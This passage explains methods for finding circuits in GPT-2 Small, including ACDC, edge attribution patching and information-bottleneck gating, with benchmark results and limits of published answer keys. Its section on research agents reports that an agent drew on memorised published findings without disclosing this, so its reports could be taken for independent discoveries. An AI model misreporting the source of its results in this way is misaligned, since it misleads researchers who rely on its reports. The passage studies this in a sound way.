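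A suitable control prompt swaps the first names ("Yesterday Tom Reed met Anna Clark"), which makes "Clark" the right answer and changes the activations from the second word onwards. Changing only the last word to "Tom" also makes "Clark" the right answer, but it leaves every head's output at earlier positions unchanged, because GPT-2's heads can't attend to later positions. Patching those outputs would change nothing, so the search would miss every head that contributes to the answer only at positions before the last word.

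The researcher measures how much each of the 144 heads adds directly to the logit difference at the final "Anna". This takes little enough compute to do for every head, so the researcher doesn't need labels to choose which ones to measure.

Suppose L6H9 and L7H10 rank highly and attend from the final "Anna" to "Reed". Both have strong induction scores, so induction is the natural hypothesis. The researcher can also use the labels to make testable predictions about other heads. L5H1 needs a match of at least two tokens, and only "Anna" matches here, so it should contribute little. L10H7 should attend to "Reed" and lower the logit for "Reed". If a head without a label ranks highly, the researcher has to study it as carefully as the others.

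An induction head needs an earlier head to mark "Reed" as the word after "Anna". L4H11 is the clearest previous-token head, so it is the first candidate. Richard Wang's communication map, which links heads whose weights match, could suggest other candidates.

The researcher tests the link with path patching, replacing L4H11's output at "Reed" and "Clark" with its output on the swapped prompt, but only along the path to L6H9's keys. If the hypothesis is right, L6H9's attention should move from "Reed" towards "Clark". The researcher then tests the other earlier heads, because several may supply the same information. L6H9 has 72 earlier heads and three inputs, so there are 216 paths to test. In a model this small, labels mainly help the researcher choose which paths to test first. They save more work in larger models, where testing every path may be impractical.

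Finally, the researcher tests the whole proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it on the prompts set aside earlier. They also ablate groups of similar heads together, since self-repair can hide the effect of losing one head.

At every step, a label can suggest a hypothesis or which test to run first. It can't replace the test, and it is never a good reason to leave a head out. Someone relying on attention-based labels alone would have missed all four S-inhibition heads in the name task, and would have wrongly concluded that the usual induction heads complete "1732 is smaller than 17".

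### Automatic pruning with ACDC

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit research into choosing a task and a measure, choosing the units to study, and patching repeatedly to remove unneeded connections. It automates the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

ACDC starts with the whole model as its circuit $H$ and moves from the output towards the input. At each component it tries to remove every incoming connection, one at a time, by replacing what the connection carries with its value on a control prompt. It then measures the KL divergence between the full model $G$ and what is left. It deletes the connection permanently if

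$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without that connection and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. For example, take a threshold of 0.01 and a current divergence of 0.050. A removal that raises the divergence to 0.054 becomes permanent, and one that raises it to 0.070 does not.

The order of the tests can matter because each test compares the new circuit with the current one. If two heads can each do a job alone, ACDC can remove the first one it tests, because the second still does the job, but it then has to keep the second. Within a layer, Conmy and colleagues tested higher-numbered heads first, so ACDC would tend to keep the lower-numbered head of such a pair. Head numbers are arbitrary, so this choice would not reflect anything about the model. They found one case in which the order affected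 the result.

On the task of predicting a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections. Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand, and the 68 included all five component types in their circuit. This is good evidence that ACDC kept few irrelevant connections, but it doesn't show how many real ones it missed. Wang and colleagues had also identified every head in a circuit that ACDC found for the name task.

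ACDC's results depended heavily on the measure and the replacement activations. On the name task, it did worse when Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence. On two tiny models that other researchers had built to run known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from control prompts, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

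### Estimating every connection at once

ACDC needs one run of the model for each connection it tests. Attribution patching instead estimates the effects from gradients, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied this to connections in a method called edge attribution patching (EAP).

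Consider a connection from component $u$ to component $v$. Let $x_u$ be what $u$ writes on the original prompt and $x'_u$ what it writes on the control. The input to $v$ is a sum of earlier outputs, so patching the connection changes that input by $x'_u - x_u$. If $L$ is the measure of performance, the estimated loss from patching is

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

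where $x_v$ is the input to $v$ and the gradient comes from the original run. EAP calculates this for every connection, ranks the connections by the size of their scores, and keeps the top $k$. It can't use KL divergence as ACDC does. The divergence between the model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient there is zero and every connection would score zero.

The estimate assumes that the measure changes in a straight line, which can be badly wrong. For example, if the measure is $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and patching moves $x$ from 6 to −6, the measure falls by 0.995, but EAP estimates a fall of only 0.03 because the curve is almost flat at 6. A variant called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") averages the gradient over several points between the control and the original. With five evenly spaced steps, it estimates a fall of 0.98. The same problem can arise in an attention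 head that gives nearly all its attention to one token, since a small change to the query has little effect but a large one can move the attention elsewhere.

### Learning which components can tolerate noise

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, avoid control prompts altogether. Their method adds random noise to every component and learns how much each one can tolerate. If $h_i$ is the output of head $i$, the method replaces it with

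$$\hat h_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is noise with the same average and spread as the head's outputs on the current batch of prompts, and the gate $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the gates together to keep the model's predictions close to the original while letting through as little information as possible. This trade-off is called an information bottleneck. The heads whose gates stay most open form the circuit. A second version puts a gate on each connection.

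The method still depends on the choice of prompts. The noise is centred on each head's average, so much of what a head writes on every prompt probably remains when its gate closes. As with mean ablation, the resulting circuit may therefore leave out heads that contribute something that stays constant across prompts.

Bian and colleagues found that, on GPT-2 Small, their method recovered the published heads for the name task better than ACDC and attribution patching did, but ACDC did better on the year task. They suggest that the year task is harder for their method because it has many right answers. When they selected connections instead of heads, their circuits performed better than those from ACDC and EAP on both tasks.

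### How many published heads the methods recover

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six algorithms on the name task in GPT-2 Small: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, the information-bottleneck method, EAP-GP and CD-T. EAP-GP adapts the path along which it averages gradients, and CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model. The researchers compared each algorithm's 15 highest-scoring components with a list of 15 published heads.

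To measure faithfulness, they used

$$F = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - y_{\text{control}}}{y_{\text{original}} - y_{\text{control}}}$$

where each $y$ is a logit difference. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the full model on a control prompt. For the patching score, the connections outside the circuit carry their values from the control prompt. For the ablation score, the components outside it output zero.

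| Algorithm | Published heads in its top 15 | Patching score | Ablation score | Time, including scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 66 s |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 87 s |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 140 s |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 3,322 s |
| Information bottleneck | 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 63 s |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 25 s |

GPT-2 Small has 156 heads and MLPs, so 15 random picks would include one or two published heads on average. The three EAP methods do far better, and they mainly find name movers and S-inhibition heads. ACDC does barely better than chance, but the comparison is unfair because ACDC has no preset number of connections to keep, and Seth and colleagues had to convert its output into a fixed number of components. They also ran each algorithm only once.

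Seth and colleagues conclude that CD-T found a circuit as faithful as the others without any of the published heads, but their results don't show this. They checked only the top 15 components for overlap with the published heads, but measured the faithfulness of the whole circuit, which was much larger. In a Llama model, the same setting kept 70% of all components. In GPT-2 Small, that would be about 109 of 156, which could easily include many of the published heads. Also, 12 of CD-T's top 15 components were MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left out of their circuit, so at most three could have matched.

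The perfect patching scores are also less impressive because the circuits are large. In a separate check, the EAP-IG circuit scored only 2.1 times as high as an equally large random set of components.

### Recovering the links between heads

A list of heads doesn't show how they work together. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) tests whether one ordinary run of the model is enough to recover the published links between heads, including whether each link passes through a head's queries, keys or values.

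Their method, UNPACK, holds every attention weight and MLP activation at its value from that run and traces credit for a prediction backwards. It divides a head's credit among the positions the head attended to, in proportion to what each contributed to the head's output. It then splits each position's credit equally among the query, key and value inputs and passes it to the earlier components that produced them. Starting the trace from a chosen head instead of the prediction gives a ranking of the heads that feed into that head.

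Chen and colleagues did this for 100 sentences from the name task. The table shows the rank of the highest-ranked head in each class, first among heads from layer 1 onwards and then among all heads.

| Published link | Through | Median rank, without layer 0 | How often found | Median rank, with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition → name mover | Queries | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| Duplicate-token → S-inhibition | Values | 1 | 95% | 1 |
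| Induction → S-inhibition | Values | 2 | 96% | 5 |
| Previous-token → induction | Keys | 3 | 98% | 7 |

The distinction between query and key inputs is also mostly right. S-inhibition heads rank first among the inputs to the name movers' queries but only tenth among the inputs to their keys, where they appear in 48% of cases.

Leaving out layer 0 makes the results look cleaner. Two of the three published duplicate-token heads, L0H1 and L0H10, are in that layer, so without it the second row depends entirely on L3H0. Chen and colleagues justify the exclusion by comparing the name sentences with control sentences in which no name repeats. L3H0's share of the credit flowing into the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on the controls, while L0H1's rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. They suggest that layer 0 heads act like a constant, contributing to every prompt whether or not it contains the task.

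This comparison can't identify every misleading link. When Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the induction heads' queries, they found no significant effect from L3H0. Yet L3H0 looks like part of the task, because it has a median rank of 1 among the heads from layer 1 onwards that feed those queries, and its total credit at the induction heads falls by 92% on the controls. Chen and colleagues accept that a component can contribute a lot without being necessary.

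Scoring a class by its highest-ranked head can also hide members that rank low. On the year task, with layer 0 excluded, each group of published components had at least one member in the top four. But of the six heads that should feed the layer 8 MLP, L5H5 ranked second and L8H8 only 31st. Like a label, a ranking of this kind is useful for deciding which paths to patch first.

### Published labels as an answer key

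These comparisons treat published circuits as the correct answer. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) calls the heads in them "canonical ground-truths". Conmy and colleagues counted a connection as correct if it was in the published circuit and as a false positive if it wasn't. They called this measure imperfect and also tested how well the circuits performed.

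The answer key for the name task is known to be incomplete. If an algorithm finds a head that Wang and colleagues missed, this scoring counts it as a mistake. The key also differs between studies. Wang and colleagues list 26 heads, Haklay and colleagues use 18, and Seth and colleagues use 15.

A match can also come from shared assumptions. The original search used particular control sentences and left out MLPs, so a search algorithm that does the same has a better chance of finding the same heads. High overlap shows that the algorithm can reproduce the earlier search, which helps check its code, but it doesn't independently confirm that the earlier search found the right circuit. Testing on models built to run a known algorithm avoids this problem, but those models may be too simple to show how a search algorithm performs on GPT-2 Small.

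The algorithms also leave the heads unlabelled, which *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls their major downside. A researcher can look up each head's published label, but if the circuit then seems to make sense, this is partly because the researcher has reused the old explanation.

### Agents that already know the answer

Language models can repeat published explanations without anyone noticing. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their research agent, about the name circuit. Without running any experiments, it listed the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads and most of the other classes with their published roles. It made some mistakes, such as listing L1H4 and L2H2 as duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, which judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones, also showed signs of having memorized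 the circuit.

The agent never mentioned during its work that it recognised the task, and it usually avoided the published terms. Its descriptions were also imperfect, so a researcher who read only its reports could easily have taken its findings for independent discoveries.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its experimental results at all by mixing them with randomly shuffled results. Its accuracy fell clearly once more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. When less was shuffled, its accuracy hardly changed. This could mean that the agent filled the gaps from memory, or that it could still make out the real pattern.

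Haklay and colleagues also propose a test of head classes that doesn't need published labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The researchers swapped the QK and OV circuits of each pair of heads separately and measured the change on 40 prompts. They calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when heads resemble their own class more than other classes. The published classes for the name task scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups of similar sizes. This is modest but independent support for the published classes, though the test can't show what the heads in each class do.

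### How the ablation method changes the circuit

Miller and colleagues, whose tests gave the published name circuit such different scores, list six choices that researchers have to make when they ablate:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- what value to insert
- which token positions to change
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a control run
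- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Ablating heads in a normal run and restoring them in a control run can give different pictures of which heads matter. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right answer alone. Ablating one in the normal run changes nothing, so neither seems important. Restoring one in the control run brings back the answer, so both seem important. If the answer instead requires both heads, ablating either one destroys it, and restoring only one does nothing.

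Miller and colleagues therefore argue that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. Seth and colleagues' results show how much the ablation method can affect a comparison of algorithms. EAP-GP ties for the best patching score but comes fifth of six on ablation, while CD-T rises from fourth to first.

The target score also affects the size of the circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used EAP-IG to find how many connections were enough for the name task in two versions of a language model, one trained normally and one trained adversarially.

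| Share of the model's performance | Connections, ordinary training | Connections, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The two circuits are the same size at 85%, but at 95% the circuit for ordinary training is eight times as large. The counts may differ for the released GPT-2 Small, but its published name circuit reaches 87% on the original test, so a slightly stricter target could require many more connections. A researcher who fixes the target and the ablation method before searching can't adjust them afterwards to favour a circuit of familiar heads.
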